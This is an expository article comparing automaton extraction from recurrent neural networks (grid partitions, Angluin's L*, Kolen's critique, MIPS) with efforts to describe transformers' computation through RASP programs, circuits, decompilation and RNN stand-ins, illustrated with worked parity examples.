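# Extracting a Complete Description of a Transformer's Computation, Compared with Extracting Automata from Recurrent Networks

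## What would count as a complete description of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the function does its task well, but nobody writes down the method it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the network's internals. Their most ambitious goal is to find an algorithm, a list of steps, that accounts for everything a given network computes.

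In the 1990s, researchers sought complete descriptions of recurrent neural networks by extracting finite automata, which are very simple abstract machines, from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likens current efforts to find mechanisms inside language models to that work. But those language models are transformers, which process sequences quite differently from recurrent networks, so a description of one has to take a different form. For both kinds of network, a complete description is attractive because it could show that the network lacks some capability. Testing can show that a network has a capability but not that it lacks one, as Barez and colleagues point out.

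### Two ways to read "1 0 1"

Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. For "1 0 1" the answer is yes.

A recurrent network (RNN) reads the string one symbol at a time. It carries a state vector, a list of numbers whose length never changes, and at each step it computes the new state from the old state and the current symbol, always by the same rule. (GRUs and LSTMs are RNNs with more elaborate rules.) Two numbers are enough for the present task. Call them u and v, start both at 0, and update them by

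```
new u = max(0, u − 2v + x)
new v = max(0, u − 2v + x − 1)
```

where x is the symbol just read. The first 1 takes the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The 0 leaves it at (1, 0). The last 1 takes it to (2, 1). The output is u − 2v, which is 0 after an even number of 1s and 1 after an odd number, so here it is 0.

Both (0, 0) and (2, 1) stand for "even so far". The vectors differ, but the update rule uses u and v only through u − 2v, which is 0 in both cases, so the two behave identically on any continuation of the string. However long the input, this network visits only these three vectors, and they fall into two groups. That makes it a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) in disguise. A DFA consists of a finite set of states, one of them the start state and some of them accepting states, together with a rule that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. It accepts a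 string if it ends up in an accepting state. The machine for "even number of 1s" has two states:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

On "1 0 1" the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, and returns to Even. In a trained RNN, the state vectors are far messier and there are more of them, and finding the right machine takes work. One tool for this is L\*, Angluin's algorithm for learning a DFA from queries about strings.

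A transformer takes in all three symbols at once. Each position has its own vector, which starts out as a code for the symbol plus a code for the position and then passes through a fixed number of layers. Every layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vectors it read. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with h for the vectors and ℓ for the layer:

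```
h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))
h_ℓ  = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)
```

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Every part of the network reads from it and adds to it, and the final vector is simply the initial one plus all the contributions along the way. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors. For one fixed input it is close to a linear operation, but the scaling factor varies with the input, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants an exact translation.)

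Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. To update position 3, it compares that position's query with the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the softmax function turns the three scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the three values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The MLP then works on each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, ·), and another matrix multiplication.

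For "1 0 1", a head could spread its weight equally over all positions up to and including its own, with value 1 for the symbol 1 and value 0 for the symbol 0. It would write 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third, all in the same step. The MLP at the third position can then compute that there were two 1s from the fraction 2/3 and the position number 3. No running result passes from the second position to the third.

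### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, observed that RNNs had finite automata as an abstract model, while transformers had nothing comparable. They proposed a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). A RASP program manipulates sequences of the same length as its input. It starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds the rest with operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer.

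Elementwise operations apply some function at each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` corresponds to a head's attention pattern: it takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition, and returns a square table with one row per query, true wherever the condition holds between that key and that query. `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values and averages, row by row, the values in the columns marked true. Here is a program for the even-number task:

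```
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
ones  = 1 if tokens == "1" else 0
frac  = aggregate(prevs, ones)
count = frac * (indices + 1)
even  = (count % 2 == 0)
```

On "1 0 1" it evaluates as follows.

| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| `prevs` | rows [T, F, F], [T, T, F], [T, T, T] |
| `ones` | [1, 0, 1] |
| `frac` | [1, 1/2, 2/3] |
| `count` | [1, 1, 2] |
| `even` | [F, F, T] |

The last entry is the answer for the whole string, and the earlier ones are the answers for "1" and "1 0".

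A RASP program also puts an upper bound on the number of layers and heads a task requires, because each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a layer after everything it depends on. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, such as reversing, sorting and counting symbols, and most reached an accuracy of at least 99.5%. However, a short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. RASP puts no limit on what an elementwise operation may compute, so `count % 2` takes one line, but a real MLP would have to approximate a function that flips its value at every whole number, over a range that grows with the length of the string.

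### Why exactness is too cheap

In one sense, a network's weights and architecture are already a perfect description of it, because they fix its output on every input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it strange that researchers in the field can measure everything in a network to arbitrary precision and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the networks they study.

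A lookup table is also an exact description. A transformer has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length (its context window), so in principle one could list every possible input with its output. For strings of 0s and 1s up to length 150, the table would have about 2.9 × 10^45 rows, which is too many to store, let alone learn anything from. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, also makes use of the finite number of inputs, because it has to list the values that each step of a program can take.

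Requiring the description to be a program is not enough to make it readable. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate transformers into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention. For one small network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the direct translation is 16,201,616 lines long, and pruning reduced it to three. The long version is about as unreadable as the weights, and the three-line version is the one we would want to call a description of the algorithm.

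### What is left to ask for

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A reasonable working definition is that a complete description predicts the network's output on every input in a stated domain, explains every part of the network that contributes to that output, and is short enough to read.

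The domain matters because "every input" means different things for different objects. The two-state machine above covers infinitely many strings, most of which a transformer with a context window of 150 cannot take as input. Checking a uniform sample of inputs also leaves gaps. Of all the binary strings up to length 150, half have the full 150 symbols and fewer than one in a million have under 130, so the sample would test almost no short inputs. The required precision matters too, since a prediction might need to match only the network's verdict or its probabilities to several decimal places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this choice depends on what the explanation is for, and that interpreting a network makes sense only relative to some precision and some way of measuring it.

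Existing explanations most often fail the clause about unexplained parts. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis which finds that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. That may be true, but it leaves open how many other parts contribute to the same answer. One test, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), replaces every internal quantity that the explanation does not mention with a value drawn from some baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour survives. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out a stricter test for a proposed set of parts C inside a model M, using a performance score F. When any subset K of C is removed from both C and M, the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small. If C fails without K while the whole model still works without K, then something outside C can do the same job, and the explanation has missed it. Neither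 test is conclusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a pared-down explanation may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs, and recommends further tests on inputs designed to bring out alternative mechanisms.

A description can also mention every part of a network without explaining any of them, for example by labeling each component "a mathematical function". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring that one can rebuild each component from its explanation alone, to within a fixed tolerance. Among the explanations that pass, it prefers the one with the shortest description. Using brevity only to choose among explanations that are already faithful enough seems right, because a short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is short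 but no easier to understand than the files it was made from. How short a description needs to be depends on the reader, and no formula can determine it.

A description could meet all these conditions and still get the mechanism wrong. The automaton and the RASP program are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they produce the same output on every string, but the automaton flips a single bit while the program counts. Interventions reveal this difference. If we stop the RNN after "1 0", overwrite its state (1, 0) with (0, 0), and let it read the final 1, its answer changes from even to odd. If we overwrite the second entry of `count` or `even` in the program, the third entry still comes out even, because the program recomputes it from the symbols. The two-state machine would therefore predict every output of a transformer that runs the counting program, but misdescribe how the transformer computes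 it. The steps of a mechanistically faithful description correspond to steps the network carries out, and the evidence for this correspondence comes from interventions like these.

The gap also appears in trained networks. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but when Weiss and colleagues removed one, average accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller network's attention was nearly uniform, and they concluded that it had learned to count how often each symbol occurs and produce the sorted string from the counts, a shortcut that a small alphabet makes possible. Interventions also do not always narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, the odd-or-even question for strings of length two, and found that two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly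 as explanations of the network.

### Circuits and programs

Interpretability researchers have so far mostly extracted circuits from transformers. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation containing the parts that matter for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the flows of information between them. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits pick out the part of the graph responsible for one specific output token.

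A circuit for the counting transformer on "1 0 1" would have edges from positions 1, 2 and 3 into an attention head at position 3, from there into an MLP, and from there to the output. The circuit for "1 0 1 1" would have another position and another edge, and the first circuit doesn't determine how to draw the second. The RASP line `select(indices, indices, <=)` covers both strings and every longer one, because it gives the rule for which positions each position attends to. RASP programs accept inputs of any length, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) states in its review of the language.

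Huang and colleagues make the same comparison for a network that copies a string in which no symbol repeats. The symbol that determines the next output could be at any position, so a circuit has to connect the prediction to every position, whereas the program needs one aggregation. Most of the circuit's connections are redundant on any given input. Huang and colleagues also object that a circuit shows which pathways matter but not what the components along them compute. Ignoring positions and treating each head as a single node removes the dependence on length, but it makes this second problem worse, since one node may then stand for many separate steps of the program.

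Still, a circuit requires less of the network than a program does. A program can cover all input lengths only if the network does the same thing at every length, and training does not guarantee that. Huang and colleagues accept that some transformers may rely on heuristics that fail on longer inputs, and there may be no short program that describes those transformers.

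## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

The hand-built RNN for "even number of 1s" visits only three vectors, so it was easy to see which ones represent the same state. A trained network may visit a new vector at almost every step, so to extract a finite automaton from it, we have to decide which vectors count as the same state.

### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks with N state neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1. They divided each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into a grid of q^N cells, and treated each cell as a possible state of the automaton.

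The procedure explores the cells breadth first, trying all strings of length 1 before any of length 2. It starts at the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol of the alphabet, and finds which cell contains the new vector. If the search has not reached that cell before, the cell becomes a new state, which is accepting if the network's output neuron is above 0.5. If the search has already reached the cell, the procedure only records the transition. Many different vectors can fall in one cell, but the search continues only from the first one it finds there. The search ends once every state has a transition for every symbol. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states to produce the smallest equivalent DFA.

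In Omlin and Giles's worked example, the network has two state neurons and q is 3, so there are nine cells. The search reaches six of them, and the resulting six-state automaton accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row. Four states are enough for that language. One is for strings that already contain three 0s in a row, and the other three are for the remaining strings, depending on whether they end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s.

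The extracted automaton depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from the same network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8. All three classified every training string correctly, but only the smallest, from q = 3, was the automaton that had generated the training data. The other two made mistakes on new strings. Omlin and Giles therefore recommended starting with q = 2, increasing it, and keeping the first automaton that fits the training set.

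This worked very well for learning the language. They trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings labeled by a random ten-state DFA. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average, while the automata chosen by the rule were wrong only 0.02% of the time. But an automaton that is almost always right about the language cannot predict the network's errors, so it is an inaccurate description of the network.

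The grid also becomes unmanageable as networks grow, because each extra neuron multiplies the number of cells by q. With q = 2, eight neurons give 256 cells and fifty give about 10^15. The search only visits cells that some input reaches, which made the method practical for small networks, but a large network still has far too many such cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method with q = 2 on GRUs and LSTMs. After 1,000 seconds the search was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, and the partial automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the strings they did cover, but Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be only because the grid was so fine that each vector had its own cell, which would make the automaton little more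 than a lookup table.

Other researchers collected a sample of state vectors and grouped them into k clusters. This avoids the grid, but the researchers must choose k, and if k is too small, vectors that behave differently end up in the same cluster. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that limiting the clustering to keep the computation manageable can make the result less faithful to the network. Both methods fix the partition before extraction begins and have no way to correct it if it is too coarse.

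### Learning an automaton from queries

L\*, which Angluin published in 1987, learns a DFA by querying a teacher and does not use state vectors. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a DFA and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

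Being able to choose queries makes the problem much easier. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labeled strings is NP-hard, but L\* runs in time polynomial in the number of states when it can use both kinds of query. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains this before applying L\* to transformers.

L\* keeps its answers in a table whose rows are labeled by strings and whose columns are labeled by suffixes. Each entry records whether the string followed by the suffix is in the language. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states, because adding some suffix to both produces one string that is in the language and one that is not.

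For "even number of 1s", the table begins with the empty string, ε, as its only state and only suffix. L\* also fills in the rows for the one-symbol strings.

| String | followed by ε |
|---|---|
| ε (state) | yes |
| 0 | yes |
| 1 | no |

The row for 0 is the same as the row for ε, so reading 0 leads back to the starting state. The row for 1 matches no existing state, so L\* makes 1 a second state and queries its two extensions.

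| String | followed by ε | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| ε (state) | yes | Even, accepting |
| 1 (state) | no | Odd; Even goes to Odd on 1 |
| 0 | yes | Even stays in Even on 0 |
| 10 | no | Odd stays in Odd on 0 |
| 11 | yes | Odd goes to Even on 1 |

Every extension now matches a state, so the table defines a complete DFA. It is the two-state machine we already know. L\* submits this DFA as an equivalence query, and the teacher confirms it. The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

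This language is so simple that the first guess is correct. Suppose instead that the number of 1s has to be a multiple of three. The table fills up as before, except that the entry for 11 is now "no", the same as for 1. L\* therefore proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings with no 1s at all. The teacher returns the counterexample 111. The proposed machine treats 1 and 11 as the same state, but appending another 1 gives 11, which is not in the language, and 111, which is. L\* adds the suffix 1 as a second column:

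| String | followed by ε | followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε (state) | yes | no |
| 1 (state) | no | no |
| 11 (new state) | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no |
| 110 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The new column separates 11 from 1, and the resulting three-state machine is correct. Each counterexample adds at least one state in this way, and L\* never proposes a machine larger than the smallest correct one. L\* therefore makes at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest correct machine has states.

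### A network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues used a trained RNN as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard, and for idealised RNNs with unlimited precision they are undecidable. Random testing is one substitute, but a random string seldom reveals the difference when the network and the DFA are nearly the same.

They solved this by building a second, rough automaton from a partition of the network's state space, much as Omlin and Giles did, and comparing it with the DFA that L\* proposes. The partition starts as a single cell. Both automata are meant to match the same network, so if they classify a string differently, at least one is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which.

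We can follow a simplified version in which L\* proposes the two-state machine for the hand-built network, whose three vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

At first, the whole state space is one cell. The method pairs this cell with Even, because the network starts at (0, 0) and L\*'s machine starts in Even. Reading a 1 moves the network to (1, 0), which is in the same cell, but moves L\*'s machine to Odd. The cell now corresponds to two states that behave differently, which is a conflict. The network accepts ε and rejects 1, as L\*'s machine does, so the machine is right about both strings and the cell is too coarse. The method splits the cell between the two vectors, for example along the line u = 1/2.

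The exploration starts again, now with (0, 0) and (1, 0) in separate cells, paired with Even and Odd. Reading a second 1 gives (2, 1), which falls on the same side of the line as (1, 0), while L\*'s machine has returned to Even. The network accepts 11 and rejects 1, so the machine is right again and the method makes another split.

On the third pass, each vector has its own cell. From (2, 1), the network moves to (0, 0) on a 0 and to (1, 0) on a 1, as L\*'s machine predicts. No conflict remains, so the method accepts the proposal. Both (0, 0) and (2, 1) are paired with Even, which is allowed because the rough automaton does not have to be minimal.

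In general, a conflict involves two strings w₁ and w₂ that reach the same cell but different states of L\*'s machine. That machine is minimal, so it classifies w₁s and w₂s differently for some suffix s. (In the example, s was always empty.) The method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If L\*'s machine misclassifies either one, that string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the machine is right about both, the network also classifies them differently, so the cell needs splitting. The method also compares the network's classification with the machine's at every vector it explores, and returns any mismatch as a counterexample.

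On trained networks, Weiss and colleagues make the splits with a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as it can from the vectors on either side. Each split adds only one cell, however many dimensions the state space has, so the partition grows with the number of conflicts, which avoids the q^N problem. The first split is more aggressive, cutting along up to ten dimensions in their experiments, because a very coarse partition can lead the method to accept a tiny, wrong automaton. For the same reason, the user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

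Every counterexample is a string that the network classifies differently from the proposed automaton, so L\* never adds a state without evidence from the network. Acceptance of an automaton is weaker evidence, because the search follows only one vector in each cell. In the hand-built network, each final cell contains a single reachable vector, so the search covered everything the network can do. A cell in a trained network may contain many vectors, so the method can accept an automaton that is not equivalent to the network.

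### Results on trained networks

The standard benchmark was the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages. They include "no three 0s in a row" and "an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s", and none needs more than five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each, and their method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds every time. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) later extracted faithful automata for all seven by instead merging states that appear to behave alike.

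A more demanding test used 54 networks, each trained on a randomly generated regular language whose smallest DFA had five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method extracted exactly the target automaton from 36 of them. In 16 of the 18 groups of three networks, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on more than 99% of sampled strings at every length tested. In one case the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly, an example of the premature acceptance just described.

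The results were less clear when a network had not fully learned its language. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks, each on a simple language, until they made no mistakes on 20,000 or more training strings and 2,000 test strings. The languages were a simple form of email address, strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order with letters scattered among them, and a simplified list format with eight symbols. The method ran for up to 400 seconds on each network.

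| Language | String the network wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 25.net | 134 | Nearly random on the training set |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11 | 118 | 100% on the training set, over 99.9% on sampled strings |
| Lists | [S, | 441 | 100% on the training set and on sampled strings |

Finding these errors is probably the method's most useful result. The email network had a perfect test score, but it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method found this string within seconds, while random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. For the digits, L\* proposed the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds. The comparison then ran for another 85 seconds before it produced "aca11", which showed that the network had learned a different language.

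The automata fall short as complete descriptions. The one for emails does not predict the network's behavior, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could. The one for lists predicts its network almost perfectly, but it has 441 states and, with eight symbols, 3,528 transitions, for a language that can be defined in a sentence. Weiss and colleagues argue that this size reflects real complexity in the network, since every state is there because of some concrete input. That seems right, but an automaton that faithfully records a network's accidental errors may be no easier to read than the network's weights.

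### Grammars and programs

Some languages, such as balanced brackets, have no DFA, because a machine has to track how many brackets are open and a DFA needs a separate state for each possible number. When Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets mixed with letters, L\* produced automata that were correct to a growing nesting depth, and each counterexample typically added one more level. Both extractions reached depth 8 within 400 seconds. With random sampling in place of the rough automaton, they reached only depths 2 and 3. The GRU extraction also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, and the next automaton no longer matched brackets quite correctly.

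Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated this succession of automata as the data. Suppose L\* proposes a machine for "ab", then one for "ab" and "aabb", then one that also accepts "aaabbb". Each machine is the previous one with another "ab" inserted in the middle. If we assume that this continues forever, the language has a two-line grammar:

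```
S → a b
S → a S b
```

This is a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can nest without limit. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm finds the piece each automaton adds to the previous one and where it attaches, then turns the repeated step into a rule. Sequences from L\* are noisy in practice, so the algorithm discards any piece that appears only once. On LSTMs trained on 15 languages, it recovered ten grammars correctly and one partially, and got four wrong.

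The assumption that the pattern continues forever is about the language and may not hold for the network. Yellin and Weiss say they want to generalise beyond what the network learned, and note that RNNs get less accurate as nesting gets deeper. Their grammars, like the automata of Omlin and Giles, can therefore fit the language better than the networks they come from, and to that extent they do not describe those networks. Other researchers have extracted weighted automata, which assign each string a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no.

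*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that converts RNNs into Python programs. MIPS first searches for the smallest RNN that performs a task without error, then looks for structure in its state vectors. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 state vectors formed four tight clusters, as expected if the network stores two bits. In other tasks the vectors lay on a grid, which suggests that the network stores integers. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5 × k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. Replacing the vectors with bits or integers turns the update rule into a lookup table, and MIPS then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

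For binary addition, the heart of the resulting program is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

where c and d are the two digits just read, a is the output digit, b is the carry, and ^ is "exclusive or". This is the method of addition taught in school. Michaud and colleagues proved with a verification tool that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof is about the program, however. It extends to the network only if the network's vectors stay in the four clusters on inputs nobody has tried.

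Integer variables make descriptions much shorter. A DFA for a running total needs one state for every possible total, while a program needs only one variable and an addition. But the choice of variables also matters. Multiplying every state vector of an RNN by an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, so the coordinates a trained network uses are largely arbitrary. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, MIPS without its simplification steps produced a program full of constants like 198 and 483, in which every variable depended on several others. With those steps, it produced a program that stored the last five inputs in a queue and added them.

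MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including the running odd-or-even question but not balanced brackets. In some failures, the structure was nearly complete, but noise put wrong integers into a few entries of the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted. In others, such as deciding which number has occurred most often, the network seemed to store information in continuous quantities, so there was no finite set of states to find.

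### Does the automaton belong to the network or the observer?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that it is dangerous to assume RNNs have finitely many states, because the extracted states may be products of the partition one chose.

He started from the usual definition of a state, in which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Points that are close together in state space may not meet this condition. In one of his examples, a network with three state units starts from each of a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, the points are on both sides of the threshold that determines the output. Because the points diverge exponentially, some in the same cell will eventually produce different outputs, however small we make the cells. The extracted machine then appears to move at random between states, although the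 network is deterministic.

Kolen's other example is a point moving steadily around a circle. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each rotation produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The sequences produced by points of all speeds form a language that requires a context-free grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes too complex for any context-free grammar, even though the motion is the same. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, which Kolen wrote with Pollack, concludes that neither the number of states nor the class of language is an objective property of the underlying system.

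This objection is a serious problem for the grid method, which did give different automata for different values of q. Kolen conceded that the objection may not matter to someone who only wants an automaton and will throw the network away, which is close to what Omlin and Giles were doing. But he pointed out that tractable algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, and cited Angluin's.

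L\* answers much of the objection. A network trained to accept or reject strings defines a language through its own classifications, without an observer having to supply them. If the language is regular, it has exactly one smallest DFA. L\* separates two states only when it has found a continuation after which the network's classifications differ, which is Kolen's own criterion. The partition that Weiss and colleagues use affects which counterexamples they find and when they stop looking, but not which automaton is correct.

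The answer is weaker for networks that output probabilities, because someone has to choose how to convert the probabilities into decisions to accept or reject a string. Yellin and Weiss accepted a string only if the network gave each of its symbols, and the end of the string, a probability above some threshold. A different threshold may define a different language, so the observer's choice matters again.

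L\* also can't guarantee that a suitable automaton exists. If the network's language is not regular, L\* keeps producing larger automata until someone stops it, and the size of the last one depends partly on the time limit. Kolen's diverging points remain a problem for the equivalence check, which follows one vector per cell and assumes that the other vectors in that cell behave the same way.

Finally, L\* learns only from the network's outputs, so even a correct automaton is guaranteed only to match the network's behaviour. Evidence that it also matches the network's internal mechanism has to come from interventions on the network's state.

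## Extracting finite automata from transformers through a recurrent stand-in

Weiss and colleagues' equivalence check follows a network's state from one symbol to the next. A transformer has no such state, and the BERT-style transformers discussed here reprocess the whole sequence when we append a symbol. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore trained an RNN to imitate the transformer and extracted the automaton from the RNN.

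### Training the stand-in

BERT is an early language model from Google in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones. A BERT-style classifier puts an extra token in front of the string and computes its answer from that token's final vector. This is the classification vector, written c(w) for a string w.

The stand-in reads w one symbol at a time and ends in a state h(w). Training minimizes two losses. The label loss measures how far the stand-in's answer on w is from the transformer's answer. Because the target is the transformer's answer rather than the correct one, the stand-in should also learn the transformer's mistakes. The vector loss measures how far h(w) is from c(w).

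With the label loss alone, the stand-in would learn to give the same answers as the transformer, but its states could be arranged in any way. The vector loss trains those states to match the transformer's classification vectors. If the match is good, each region that the extraction finds in the stand-in's state space is also a region of the transformer's classification vectors.

Neither loss makes the stand-in's steps correspond to steps in the transformer. The stand-in computes h("1 0 1") from h("1 0") and the final symbol, whereas the transformer computes c("1 0 1") from all three symbols without using c("1 0"). Zhang and colleagues call the transitions a simulation.

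There may be no update rule for the stand-in to learn. In the language where the number of 1s must be a multiple of three, the strings 1 and 11 are both rejected, so a transformer trained only on yes-or-no labels can give them the same classification vector. But adding another 1 brings only 11 into the language, so if c(1) and c(11) are the same, no rule can compute the next vector from the current one. The vector loss then pushes the stand-in's states for the two strings together, while the label loss requires them to differ. This problem doesn't arise for "even number of 1s", because the label already identifies the state.

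### How well the automata matched

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars and several other small languages. They used about a thousand strings to measure how often the language, the transformer, the stand-in and the automaton agreed with one another. The agreement between the transformer and the automaton matters most here.

| Language | Agreement between transformer and automaton |
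|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 1.0000 |
| Parity | 0.9963 |
| Tomita 3 | 0.9731 |
| Tomita 5 and 6, Mod 3, Mod 5 | about 0.69 to 0.76 |

The other rates were also 1.0000 for Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, the only star-free languages among the seven. A language is star-free if we can build it from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition. This allows rules such as "no three 0s in a row" but excludes any that depend on whether a count is odd or even, or on its remainder after division by three. So the method did best on languages that don't require this kind of counting.

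On the languages that the transformer had not learned, the automata grew to about 30 states, although the target machines had fewer than ten. When Weiss and colleagues extracted oversized automata from RNNs, they could argue that every state reflected something the network did. That argument is weaker here because the evidence for the extra states comes from the stand-in's behavior, so those states may reflect the transformer's errors or the stand-in's own. Agreement of around 0.7 isn't much reassurance either, since a machine that rejects every string would reach 0.7 if the transformer rejected 70% of the test strings.

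### The parity result

The parity result is much stranger, because the stand-in agrees with the transformer on only 0.4994 of the strings, about chance level, yet the automaton extracted from that stand-in agrees on 0.9963.

If both rates come from the same strings, the automaton and the stand-in must disagree about half the time. The automaton differs from the transformer on only 0.37% of strings, so its agreement with the stand-in must be within 0.37 percentage points of the stand-in's 49.94% agreement with the transformer. But L\* learned the automaton from the stand-in, and nothing in the method's design predicts that the automaton will match the transformer so much better than the stand-in does.

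String length is one plausible explanation. L\* can find the two-state parity machine from strings of at most two symbols. If the stand-in classifies short strings correctly but misclassifies long ones, L\* would propose the correct machine, and the equivalence check, which follows one vector per cell, could accept it before reaching any string that the stand-in misclassifies. The machine would then classify the long test strings correctly too, and would match the transformer if the transformer also classified them correctly.

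This happened in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, where Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on parity with strings of 32 symbols. On average the networks stayed correct for only about 17 symbols, and near the end of 100-symbol strings they did no better than chance. The extraction still returned the exact parity machine for two of the three. That machine described long-string behaviour poorly, agreeing with the networks on 49.6% of the last ten positions on average.

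A simple error in Zhang and colleagues' table would also explain the 0.4994. We can't determine which explanation is right from overall agreement rates, but we could from rates broken down by string length. Either way, the parity result is not evidence that the stand-in carries the transformer's behaviour over to the automaton, because if the figure is correct, the automaton matched the transformer despite the stand-in.

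### Doing without the stand-in

At best, then, the method gives a summary of behaviour checked on about a thousand strings. Even perfect agreement on 1,000 independently drawn strings would show only that the disagreement rate on strings of the same kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. It would not guarantee agreement on longer strings.

A sample can miss many of an extracted automaton's errors. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) extracted an 18-state DFA for one LSTM that was wrong on only 0.0002% of a hidden validation set. A more thorough search then found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially.

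They had also applied automata learning directly to transformers, a year before Zhang and colleagues. L\* needs only labels, which a transformer can supply without an RNN. Muškardin and colleagues replaced the equivalence query with extensive testing and ignored the networks' internals. Their method won a contest in extracting simple models from trained networks, described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). The contest included two transformers. One was a tiny classifier with a single layer and vectors of 12 numbers, which they reduced to a DFA with two states. The other had eight layers and modelled natural-language text over an alphabet of 33 symbols. Even after sorting its numerical outputs into just 20 intervals, they obtained a machine with 1,412 states, and hence more than 46,000 transitions, which is too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

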